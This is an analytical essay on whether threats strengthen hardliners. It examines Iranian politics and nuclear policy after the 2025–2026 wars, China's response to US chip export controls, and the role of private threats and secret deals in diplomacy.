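The day after the ceasefire, Iran's parliament voted 221 to 0 to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. The new law allowed inspectors in only with the approval of the Supreme National Security Council, and ruled out normal inspections until Iran had guarantees for the safety of its nuclear sites and scientists. Rouhani had fought the 2020 nuclear law when he was president, but Pezeshkian put the new law into force within a week, even though he had hoped to amend the earlier one.

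The law left the leadership some room, since the council could readmit inspectors whenever it chose. In September Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi agreed with the IAEA on how inspections might resume. But Britain, France and Germany had already begun to restore the UN sanctions that the JCPOA had lifted. They offered to hold off if Iran resumed talks with the United States, cooperated fully with the IAEA and accounted for its highly enriched uranium. Iran did not satisfy the three governments, the sanctions returned at the end of September, and the inspection agreement collapsed.

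Gallagher and her co-authors were polling Iranians by telephone that month. Only 22 percent wanted to meet the three European demands, while 73 percent said Iran should not do so without assurances that nobody would attack its nuclear programme again. The wording probably inflated the second figure, because that option began with a reminder of the attack. Still, the option fairly describes the difficulty facing any Iranian official who favoured compliance, since the Europeans could promise to withhold sanctions but not that Israel would refrain from further air strikes.

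But the June war did not push everyone with a record of compromise out of office. In August 2025 Pezeshkian made Ali Larijani, a conservative who had supported the 2015 deal, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council.

### The January protests and the killing of Khamenei

Protests over prices and the political system began on 28 December 2025 and peaked on 8 and 9 January. The security forces crushed them and killed thousands of people. Trump had declared his support for the protesters, but this seems to have motivated few of them. *Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War* (Maleki, 2026) reports an online survey in which a quarter of respondents said they had taken part. Of these, 71 percent gave dissatisfaction with the Islamic Republic as a reason, 62 percent gave prices and corruption, and 10 percent gave Trump's declaration.

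On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States began a bombing campaign that killed Ali Khamenei and dozens of senior officials. His son Mojtaba succeeded him on 8 March. A "partially effective ceasefire" began on 7 April (University of Maryland, 2026). In June the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum to end the war. Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz and receive some financial relief, with more to follow if the two governments reached a wider deal. In late August an American blockade was still in force and Trump was planning new sanctions.

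### Who governs now

On 11 and 12 August Mojtaba Khamenei formally named his senior officials. Associated Press' *After 6 months of war, hardliners consolidate power in Iran* (2026) describes the most important appointments. Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded the IRGC from its early years until 1997 and later ran for president several times as a hardliner, became secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, the post Larijani had held the previous autumn. Ahmad Vahidi kept command of the IRGC, which he had run since the bombing killed his predecessor. Hossein Taeb, a cleric who led the crackdown on protests in 2009, took over the Basij, the volunteer force that had helped suppress the January protests.

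Sascha Bruchmann of the International Institute for Strategic Studies calls them "a clique of older senior officers" who have served together for decades. The new Supreme Leader has not appeared in public since the strikes, which may have wounded him, so it is hard to tell from outside whether he directs these men or they direct him.

In his first weeks in the job, Rezaei promised to retaliate "in a seismic manner" against any new attack, and said that not a drop of oil would leave the Persian Gulf if the economic war continued. These statements do not support Trump's claim that the war had brought forward officials who were more willing to compromise. The Associated Press found that the new leaders had little faith in any agreement with Trump, after two attacks during talks.

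Pezeshkian stayed in office and kept calling for a negotiated settlement. Some mourners chanted "death to the compromiser" at him as he walked beside Ali Khamenei's coffin in July, Salem (2026) reported for CNN in *Iran's hardliners warn of a 'coup' as US truce comes under pressure*. Critics also called Araghchi, who had led the 2025 talks, a compromiser. The funeral crowd hardly represented the country, but it included the people whose loyalty the new leadership most needs.

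Hardliners also believed that events had proved them right. Reuters' *Iran's rulers survived the war* (2026) reported in June that hardliners had urged the leadership for years to show its strength by closing the Strait of Hormuz, thought Iran had won the confrontation, and now expected a reward. Yet the leadership accepted the June memorandum. A reformist former official told Reuters that one reason was the risk of new protests if living standards did not improve. If he is right, pressure still worked on a government of hardliners, but through fear of their own population combined with an offer of money.

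### The bills to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Iran has promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. It did so in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

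Iranian members of parliament were already preparing a bill to withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) during the June 2025 war. In September 2026, supporters of withdrawal submitted a bill to parliament's presiding board, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Nine days later, a deputy speaker, Ali Nikzad, said that parliament would consider withdrawal, as Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026) reported.

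By November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, had joined the argument. Press TV's *Iran's Assembly of Experts* (2026) reports that it called for the country to consider leaving the treaty and said that an overhaul of defence doctrine was "inevitable". Iran's official position that it would not build a bomb had rested heavily on Ali Khamenei's ruling that Islam forbids nuclear weapons. Since his death, it has been uncertain how much the ruling still counts. The ruling had already been losing public support. Gallagher and colleagues found that the share of Iranians who thought nuclear weapons contrary to Islam fell from 71 percent in 2014 to 47 percent in 2025.

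The debate intensified while the immediate danger receded. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) judged that the American midterm elections had made another full-scale attack less likely for now. The lower risk might have freed people to propose steps that would have seemed reckless in the summer. The debate also suited anyone who wanted something to trade in future talks.

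Seventeen months after the first attack, Iran had not withdrawn from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, said that several withdrawal bills were ready and awaited a decision by the leadership (RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026)). He added that parliament would pass one quickly once the leadership decided (Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026)).

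As with the law of 2020, parliament's enthusiasm is a poor guide to what Iran will do. Iran's leaders have neither left the treaty nor told Azizi to stop talking about it, which suggests that they have not decided to leave but want to keep the option. An unpassed bill lets them keep threatening to withdraw without giving the United States and Israel the pretext that a withdrawal might. But it also means that a small group of men, most of them now hardliners, could take Iran out of the treaty at short notice.

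### Did Iranians rally?

Gallagher and colleagues polled 1,000 people by telephone between 13 September and 13 October 2025 and found signs of a rally after the first war. Nine in ten respondents called the IRGC's missile attacks on Israel at least somewhat successful, and 86 percent said the same of the government's efforts to prevent shortages. Fifty-two percent said they trusted the authorities.

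Some of these respondents may have been afraid to answer otherwise. The pollsters checked this with list experiments, in which people say only how many statements on a list they agree with, so nobody can tell which ones. Trust measured this way was between 44 and 47 percent, so fear seems to explain some of the apparent support, but not most of it.

The rally did little for individual politicians. Pezeshkian's rating fell four points in a year to 65 percent, while Araghchi's rose from 57 to 62 percent. Views of the economy hardly changed, and three in five respondents still blamed its problems on mismanagement and corruption more than on sanctions.

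Attitudes to the nuclear programme had hardened, but mostly before the war. For the first time a majority, 51 percent, wanted Iran to have atomic bombs as well as nuclear power. The figure had been 36 percent in 2022 and had already reached 47 percent in October 2024, after Israel and Iran exchanged strikes during the war in Gaza. The four-point rise since then is within sampling error. Similarly, the bombing changed few Iranians' minds about rebuilding the programme. Afterwards 84 percent wanted to rebuild or expand it, but 80 percent had said in 2024 that they would want to rebuild it if the United States attacked.

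A smaller group in the poll helps to separate loyalty to the state from loyalty to the nation. About a fifth of respondents thought that most Iranians were afraid to voice political opinions. These respondents were very hostile to the government, and only 6 percent of them trusted the authorities. Yet 60 percent wanted to rebuild or expand the nuclear programme, as one would expect if it had become a national symbol.

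GAMAAN, a research foundation registered in the Netherlands that recruits respondents through the software Iranians use to get around internet censorship, got very different results. In its survey *Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 12-Day War* (2025), from the same weeks as the telephone poll, 44 percent blamed the Islamic Republic for starting the war and 33 percent blamed Israel. Only 27 percent approved of Khamenei's handling of it, according to Shabtab News (2025), and 36 percent wanted nuclear weapons, 15 points fewer than in the telephone poll. Nearly half (47 percent) agreed that Iran should halt enrichment to prevent another war.

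Both methods may be biased. People in a police state have reason to hide criticism of the government from a stranger who calls their home landline. GAMAAN's anonymous questionnaire avoids that problem, but its respondents are not typical of Iranians. Before weighting, 77 percent of the respondents to its June 2026 survey were men, 68 percent had been to university and fewer than 5 percent lived in the countryside. Weighting can correct those proportions, but it cannot correct the bias that arises if people who use such software are more hostile to the government than other Iranians of the same age and education. Only 22 percent of GAMAAN's weighted sample called religion very important in their lives, compared with 69 percent in face-to-face interviews by the World Values Survey in 2020. Some Iranians surely hide their views from interviewers, but a gap that wide suggests that GAMAAN's respondents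 are also more secular than the public.

Its figures are more useful for tracking change over time, since the same bias should affect each survey in roughly the same way. The table gives the political orientations Maleki reports.

| Percent of online respondents | June 2024 | Sept 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime change must come first | 35.5 | 41.3 | 46.6 |
| Transition away from the Islamic Republic | 24.2 | 21.2 | 22.9 |
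| Gradual reform within the Islamic Republic | 12.7 | 12.5 | 9.6 |
| Principles of the revolution and the Supreme Leader | 11.0 | 11.8 | 9.2 |
| None of these | 16.6 | 13.2 | 11.7 |

Support for the Supreme Leader's camp barely rose after the first war and fell after the second. Support for gradual reform, the position closest to Pezeshkian's, also fell. The killings in January came between the last two surveys and probably caused much of the decline, so the war cannot account for all of it. Still, the surveys show no sign that Iranians rallied to the state in 2026. In the June survey, 60 percent said they had been pleased to see the Islamic Republic weakened, and 24 percent said Khamenei's death had upset them.

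These respondents did not unite behind the nation's defence either. They split almost evenly on whether the American and Israeli attack was aggression against Iran. Ninety-four percent agreed with the slogan "Long live Iran", presumably because it did not commit them to any position. Support for building nuclear weapons was 27 percent, down from 36 percent the previous autumn. This makes it hard to accept a senior MP's description of leaving the NPT as a "serious national demand", quoted in Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026). The attackers also lost some sympathy because of the war. Eight percent of respondents had turned against foreign military intervention, twice as many as had come to support it.

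Iranians may have been more defiant during the war itself. A University of Qom survey found that 62.5 percent of respondents expected Iran to win within six months, according to Shafaqna's *Poll*. But an Iranian state university was interviewing people under bombardment, which gave them reasons to sound confident, and people can expect a government to win without wanting it to.

The rally of 2025 seems to have been real but shallow and brief. Mass protests began eleven weeks after the telephone poll ended and about six months after the ceasefire. Some of the protesters had probably never rallied behind the government, but approval of the missile strikes still did not give it enough support to stay in power through the winter without shooting people.

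Maleki found that 68 percent of respondents thought the June 2026 memorandum did not serve the Iranian people, including 62 percent of the Supreme Leader's supporters and 81 percent of those who wanted regime change. He suggests that some hardline supporters of the government, amid calls for revenge for Khamenei's killing, saw it as a compromise with the United States, while most of the government's opponents probably thought it would stabilise or strengthen the Islamic Republic. Reformists were the least hostile, but 48 percent of them still disapproved. This makes it harder to advocate restraint, because a deal that leaves the government in place now angers both its opponents and many of its most loyal supporters.

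### Did the attacks hand Iran to its hardliners?

The case that the attacks strengthened hardliners rests on how Iran changed between the spring of 2025 and the autumn of 2026. In the spring of 2025 it had a reformist president, a foreign minister who was negotiating, and a Supreme Leader who forbade nuclear weapons and had approved a nuclear deal before. By the autumn of 2026 it had a council run by Rezaei, a president whom mourners wished dead, and several bills to leave the NPT. Inspectors had lost much of their access. Anyone in Tehran who recommended talks had to explain why the third round would not end in bombing, as the first two had.

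The opposing view is that hardliners already ran the country. Ali Khamenei and the IRGC controlled nuclear policy whoever was president, and the government killed thousands of protesters in January 2026, before the second war. The men appointed in August were not newcomers either. On this view, if the system was always going to produce leaders like these, their capabilities matter more than their politics, and Iran is less dangerous under a hardliner with a wrecked enrichment plant than under a moderate with a working one.

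That argument is strongest for the plants, which had survived sixteen years of sabotage and were still growing, and weaker for what the bombs missed. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the June attack began, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further, and for months afterwards inspectors could not verify where it was. The attackers evidently did not think June had settled the matter, since they attacked again within nine months, this time hoping to bring down the government.

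In the first war, Israel killed many IRGC commanders, but Khamenei, Pezeshkian and Araghchi all stayed in place. The war was followed by a unanimous vote against inspectors and a harder public mood, but also by Larijani's appointment and another attempt at talks. The large change in who governed came only after the second war, largely because the bombing had left the top offices vacant. Threats can strengthen hardliners only by changing what people want or who wins an argument, whereas air strikes can also do so by killing officials, because in wartime the men best placed to replace them are those who command troops.

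The August appointments are therefore weak evidence of what a threat would do to a rival government whose leaders all survive it. The damage to diplomacy is more relevant, because it did not depend on who died. In the autumn of 2025, while Khamenei was still alive, 75 percent of Iranians in the telephone poll believed that Trump had used negotiations to buy time while Israel and the United States prepared for war. Their government resumed negotiations anyway, and the second attack came during those talks.

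## China's response to US chip export controls

Since 2018 the United States has restricted technology sales to China, first by cutting off particular companies and later by limiting what the whole country can buy. This is much milder than what happened to Iran, as the United States has never bombed a Chinese laboratory or officially threatened to. The restrictions have lasted long enough to affect Chinese industry as well as Chinese opinion.

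The domestic argument in China also differs from Iran's. Iranians disagreed about whether to limit their nuclear programme, but few people in Beijing have proposed limiting China's computing power in return for American chips. The disagreement in Beijing has mostly been about how far China should depend on American suppliers. Hardliners want to replace American technology even where it is better and still for sale, while their opponents would rather keep buying it.

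### What Washington stopped selling

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. Because ZTE relied on American chips, it stopped its main operations within weeks. President Trump then offered terms, under which ZTE paid a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow and replaced its senior managers. By July it could buy American parts again.

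Huawei, a much larger telecoms company, got no such offer. In May 2019 Washington put it on the "entity list", which effectively stopped American businesses from dealing with the company (Steinberg and Tan 2022, *Public responses to foreign protectionism*). A year later the United States extended the ban to foreign factories that used American equipment, and the Taiwanese company TSMC stopped making Huawei's best chips.

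The US rules of October 2022 applied to the whole of China. They required licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the machines for making advanced chips, and restricted Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with weaker versions that stayed just under the limits, and in October 2023 the US government lowered the limits. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI processors.

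American policy then became erratic. The government halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the stronger H200. Nvidia had to route the chips through the United States so that the government could collect 25 percent (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

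The latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 750 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2022.

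Nvidia said that same week that it had stopped shipping H200s to China. The company had just lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had arranged the sales with Trump. The board reinstated him after 11 days, but the American Enterprise Institute's *The Biggest Casualty of the Nvidia Scandal Is China* (2026) leaves open whether he will resume his support for Chinese customers.

### Self-reliance before the controls

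China was already trying to build its own chip industry before the US ban on ZTE, though critics of the export controls often say that the controls drove it to do so. In 2014 it set up a national investment fund for the industry with about 139 billion yuan, or a little over $20 billion. In 2015 it published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that aimed for 70 percent self-sufficiency in basic components and materials within ten years. Xi Jinping said in April 2016 that dependence on foreigners for core technology was China's greatest hidden danger.

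American pressure first visibly changed how Chinese officials talked about Made in China 2025, the state's industrial plan. After the Trump administration attacked the plan in 2018, state media largely stopped mentioning it, and the premier left it out of his annual report in 2019. But the government kept spending, launching a second chip fund in October 2019, five months after the US added Huawei to its Entity List, and a third in May 2024. The third fund had 344 billion yuan, about two and a half times as much as the first.

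Xi also began to cite American actions as his reason for pursuing self-reliance. In September 2018 he said that foreign protectionism was "forcing us to adopt a self-reliant approach", and added that this was not a bad thing. In September 2022 he chaired a meeting that approved a "new whole-nation system" for important technologies, under which the state directs companies, universities and laboratories towards common research goals. The October rules cannot have caused this decision, since they came a month later, but the earlier measures against Huawei may have.

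The controls probably mattered more to companies than to Xi. In 2018 Huawei spent about $11 billion on American components, and its own chip subsidiary was designing substitutes. When Washington restricted exports to Huawei, the subsidiary's head told her staff that the company would now have to use the substitutes they had spent years making, which she called "spare tyres". Other Chinese chip designers had struggled to find customers, because few companies would risk an unproven chip when they could buy a proven American one. State plans had not solved this problem, but the controls removed much of the American competition.

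China's leaders already wanted self-reliance in chips, but the US controls gave Chinese businesses a reason to want it too. This claim is narrower than the usual one about backlash, and better supported. The state's chip investment funds had also lost some prestige by the summer of 2022, when anti-corruption investigators detained several people who had run them. Without the US rules issued that October, the government might well have been slower to put so much more money into a third fund.

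### A phone and a chatbot

On 29 August 2023, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone without advance publicity, while Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, was visiting China. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had made the phone's processor with more advanced technology than the controls were meant to allow. The sanctions gave the phone a significance it would not otherwise have had. State media celebrated it, and internet users shared mock advertisements that presented Raimondo as Huawei's brand ambassador.

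DeepSeek, a small AI company in Hangzhou, became a national symbol in January 2025, when it released a model close to the best American ones. A well-known video game developer said the achievement could change the nation's destiny. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met the premier that month and attended Xi's meeting with leading entrepreneurs in February.

DeepSeek had come to stand for success without America, yet it had trained the model on about 2,000 of the American chips that Nvidia had designed to fit the 2022 limits. Liang had told an interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than a shortage of money.

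The government encouraged both celebrations, so they are weak evidence that public feeling changed spontaneously. But such public pride still matters to officials, because a minister who has spent a year praising Chinese chips would appear to doubt them if he recommended large purchases from Nvidia.

### Turning down American chips

In July 2025, Washington again allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to answer questions about security. It said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely, which Nvidia denied. Chinese officials then urged companies not to buy the H20, and in September they reportedly told the largest internet firms to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China.

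The H200 met similar resistance. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). American reluctance is unlikely to be the main reason, since The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

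In August Beijing began to let in limited numbers of H200 chips under case-by-case import licences, and ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries. Each company's allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Three months later, the American rule on remote access made it harder for Chinese companies to use chips kept abroad.

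Beijing may have refused the chips partly out of pride. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, said on television that the United States would sell China only its fourth-best chips, to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. Some Chinese leaders reportedly found this insulting. But Huawei also needed customers, and the security worry was reasonable, since American legislators had proposed putting location tracking in exported chips. The exceptions of August 2026, which let ByteDance buy some chips, suggest that officials were not acting only on pride and were also weighing the drawbacks of refusing the chips.

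Whatever the motive, relaxing the controls did not undo their effects, as Putnam might have expected. The US government found it easier to stop Chinese purchases of US chips than to restart them.

### Who gained and who lost

Huawei has gained the most. It expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Park's *The Great Decoupling* cites projections by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market will fall from 39 percent in 2024 to 8 percent in 2026, while Huawei's reaches about half. The American controls are not the only cause of this shift, because Beijing has also discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips.

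Security officials also gained influence. The Cyberspace Administration, which mainly polices the internet, now has a say in which processors companies may buy. In early 2025, Chinese authorities reportedly advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States.

The losers include most of the companies that train AI models. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Their purchases support this. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the third quarter of 2026, even though Beijing was still rationing imports.

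It is harder to show that officials lost power because they favoured trade with America. Lou Jiwei, a former finance minister, said publicly in March 2019 that Made in China 2025 had wasted taxpayers' money. A month later he lost his post as head of the national social security fund. But he was 68, past the usual retirement age, so his removal may have been routine. He had also taken a tough position towards Washington the year before, when he recommended retaliating against American soybeans, cars and aircraft.

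Liu He, the vice-premier who negotiated the trade agreement of January 2020, stayed in office and adapted. By 2021 he was reportedly leading an effort to develop new kinds of chips that the controls could not block. Officials like him could keep their influence by joining the campaign for self-reliance, much as Rouhani's government ended up defending 60 percent enrichment.

Chinese hardliners could also argue that retaliation had achieved more than patience. In September 2025, Washington extended its export restrictions to companies owned by firms already on its restricted lists. Ten days later, Beijing announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. Trump and Xi met at the end of October, and both governments suspended their new measures for a year.

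### Experiments on trade and technology

Steinberg and Tan ran three online experiments in China, each with around 3,000 people. A randomly chosen group read that the United States had raised trade barriers, and everyone then said whether China should raise or lower its own. The table shows the share who wanted higher barriers. For the second experiment, it uses the group that read about American barriers against all major trading partners.

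| Survey | No reminder | Reminded of US protectionism |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 13% | 26% |
| July–August 2019 | 53% | 68% |
| April–May 2021 | 52% | 70% |

The change between the first two surveys was even larger than the effect of the reminders. Between the two surveys, Trump raised tariffs and the US added Huawei to its Entity List. Different people answered each survey, so differences between the two groups may explain some of the change.

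In the two 2019 surveys, a parallel experiment told some respondents about American restrictions on high-technology products, which made them much less likely to favour technological cooperation with foreign firms. The question covered foreign firms in general, and in the trade experiments a wish to retaliate against the United States explained only a small part of the fall in support for open trade. American restrictions therefore seem to reduce support for interdependence with other countries in general.

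In Steinberg and Tan's second survey, some people who read about American tariffs were also told that raising China's tariffs would break World Trade Organization rules. This removed more than half of the increase in support for raising China's tariffs that came from reading about the American ones.

For *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* (2025), Lee, Larsen and Wu surveyed Chinese internet users and reminded some of them of the US-China rivalry over AI or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. The reminders made respondents more willing to share personal data with private companies, especially men and people with university degrees. The researchers think nationalism is the likely reason. But the reminders also convinced people that data helps Chinese companies compete in AI, so some respondents may simply have learned that their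 data was useful. People may also be less willing to share data in practice than they say they are in a survey.

Sha (2023), in *The Political Economy of Trade Deliberalization*, found a stronger backlash to the trade war in Chinese regions that traded heavily with the United States. Before the trade war, people in these regions trusted Americans more and were less nationalistic than other Chinese people. By the summer of 2018, they had moved further towards distrust and nationalism than people elsewhere in China.

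The effect on trust was small. In a city more exposed to American trade than 90 percent of others, it was 4 to 7 percent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. The effect on nationalism was substantial, at 28 to 44 percent of a standard deviation in a similarly exposed province, but that estimate relies on only one survey from before the trade war. If that estimate is right, the tariffs hurt American standing most in the places that had been friendliest to the United States.

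*Harnessing the Masses* (Yue 2021) provides the main evidence on the other side. Yue surveyed more than 3,000 Chinese citizens in two waves, in August 2018 and January 2019, about possible outcomes of the trade war. People approved of standing firm because it improved China's reputation for resolve, but expected economic losses reduced their approval. In August, expected losses influenced approval at most a fifth as much as reputation did. By January they had about half as much influence, and among people with friendlier views of the United States the two mattered almost equally. Yue found that the trade war did not raise general support for the government.

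Tariffs can therefore restrain the public once people feel the losses. Chip controls may lack this effect, because most citizens can share the national pride while losing little themselves. Most will never notice that a data centre in China has slower processors than one in the United States.

### How much computing power the controls deny

Huawei is expected to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, so its rise does not mean that the controls have failed. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips that year, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million, most of them much more powerful. Huawei's output will be equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia's to 23 million.

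Even that output depends on foreign memory. By Epoch AI's figures, about a third of Huawei's chips this year use foreign memory that it stockpiled or obtained through smugglers. If it had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028. SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about the processors themselves, calculating in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Chinese factories could make tens of millions a year if they used their advanced equipment for nothing else. But without enough memory, Huawei could not turn most of them into finished AI chips.

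Satellite images also show the gap in computing capacity between China and the US. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses them to estimate the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. The site has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, or 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

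Chinese companies have made up some of the shortage by renting remote access to chips. The Russian technology site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reported in October that this access would equal 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. This explains why Washington wrote the November rule, which may mean the 2027 figure is now too high. Smuggling has helped too. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion, although Huang told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws.

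These workarounds may be one reason Chinese models are closer to their American counterparts than Chinese chips are. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the models' possible lag at up to nine months. That is short for a country whose main chip designer produces about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

Supporters of the controls are right that selling more chips would help Chinese AI companies considerably. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. Critics are also right that the controls helped Huawei win customers and discredited the idea of relying on American suppliers. China now has less computing power than it would have had with open trade, and more people who stand to gain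 if it never buys American chips again.

### Refusing to sell and threatening to sabotage

Refusing to sell chips resembles threatening sabotage in some ways. Both come from a rival that wants to slow a technology programme, and both support the hardliners' claim that depending on the rival is dangerous. The controls are also public, explicit and deliberate, three of the features that Dafoe and his co-authors associate with provocation. China's Commerce Ministry responded to the November rule by warning of countermeasures, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman said China would "do what is necessary", according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

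People in China would probably be angrier about sabotage than they were about the export controls. Cancelling a shipment kills no one, and governments commonly decide what their own companies may export. Breaking into another country's data centre is far more hostile.

Export controls and sabotage threats call for different responses. A country that cannot buy chips can try to make them, so the controls mostly rewarded China's engineers, factories and industrial planners. Domestic chips offer no protection against air strikes and only partial protection against hackers, so China's response to the controls is weak evidence of how much a sabotage threat would help the security services.

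The controls since 2022 also differ from a deterrent threat because they contain no offer. Washington has not said that it will sell China its best chips if China accepts some limit on AI, so a Chinese official who favours limits cannot promise his colleagues anything for accepting them. ZTE, by contrast, was given a list of conditions, met them and got its suppliers back within three months. Under a threat to sabotage only projects that cross a stated line, Chinese leaders would at least know how to avoid the punishment, if they believed the threat.

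Trade restrictions leave some people in the target country with a reason to want better relations. ByteDance and Tencent, for example, still want Nvidia's chips and can tell the government so. That would be harder if Washington openly threatened to disable Chinese data centres, because the companies would have to explain why American hardware was safe to install. The Cyberspace Administration has already accused Nvidia of selling chips that could be shut down from abroad.

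## Secret threats, deniable attacks and contacts between moderates

Washington announced its chip controls openly, so Chinese leaders had to respond in front of their public. A government can instead threaten in private, attack without admitting it, or work quietly with people in the rival country who want the same outcome. If threats help hardliners mainly by humiliating the target in public, these quieter methods should help hardliners less.

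### Why private threats might do less harm

Leaders often threaten in public because backing down afterwards would embarrass them at home, which makes the threat more credible. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, extended this reasoning to the target's domestic audience. In his model, a private threat is less credible than a public one but can be just as effective, because the target's leader can give way without being punished at home.

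Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader loses 20 points by giving way, another 30 if he is seen to give way, and 60 if he is attacked. He should give way to a public threat only if he thinks the chance of an attack is above 83 percent (50 divided by 60), but to a private threat if he thinks it is above 33 percent (20 divided by 60). A private threat that he half believes can therefore succeed even when a public threat that he believes more firmly would fail.

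Kurizaki's historical example is the dispute over the Alaska-Canada border. Theodore Roosevelt privately warned the British government, which handled Canada's foreign relations, that he might send troops to hold the land he claimed. In 1903 the British member of a joint tribunal voted with the three Americans, and the British government could present the result as a legal ruling. Canadians were still furious, but they did not vote in British elections.

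Private threats may also be more believable than they look. Trager points out in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that any threat can damage the whole relationship between two states, so a government that cares little about an issue has reason not to make one. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* tested this on 1,203 Americans. Public and private threats both made respondents think a country was more likely to stand firm, and public threats had only a slightly larger effect.

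The political scientist Austin Carson extends the argument from threats to fighting. Soviet pilots fought Americans in the Korean War, and Washington knew but helped Moscow keep it secret, as Lawfare recounts in a review of Carson's book. In another review, Shulsky (2019) explains the reasoning. If neither government publicises the fighting, neither stirs up hawkish opinion in its own country or the other's, and both leaders keep room to compromise.

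But the enemy government usually knows what is happening. Preble notes that, on Carson's account, the secrecy mostly applies to the public. Secrecy may therefore keep the public from rallying behind the government or prevent widespread nationalist anger, but a security service can still use the attack to ask for money. In a one-party state, the generals who could punish a leader for giving way will probably hear about the attack too.

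According to a report on an event at Tufts University, people who learn late about a secret deal may feel blindsided and refuse to ratify it, and opponents can leak true or false details to wreck the talks. But publicity can politicise an issue, which Putnam thought was one reason diplomats valued secrecy. Woodrow Wilson toured the United States in 1919 to build public support for the Versailles Treaty, but the Senate still rejected it.

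### The missile trade of 1962

In the Cuban Missile Crisis, the threat was partly public and the main American concession was secret. On 22 October 1962, President Kennedy announced on television that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba and demanded their removal. On the evening of 27 October, his brother Robert met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, alone. In Robert Kennedy's published account, he told Dobrynin that if the Soviets did not remove the missile bases, "we would remove them". Dobrynin's cable to Moscow, which the National Security Archive reproduces, also mentions possible bombing, but records that Robert Kennedy called his demand for an answer the next day a request and not an ultimatum.

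Khrushchev had demanded that the United States remove its own missiles from Turkey. Robert Kennedy said that this could happen in four or five months, but that the president could not say so publicly, because a public trade would tear NATO apart. Nine American officials knew about the offer, according to one of them, McGeorge Bundy. They agreed that any Soviet reference to the offer would void it.

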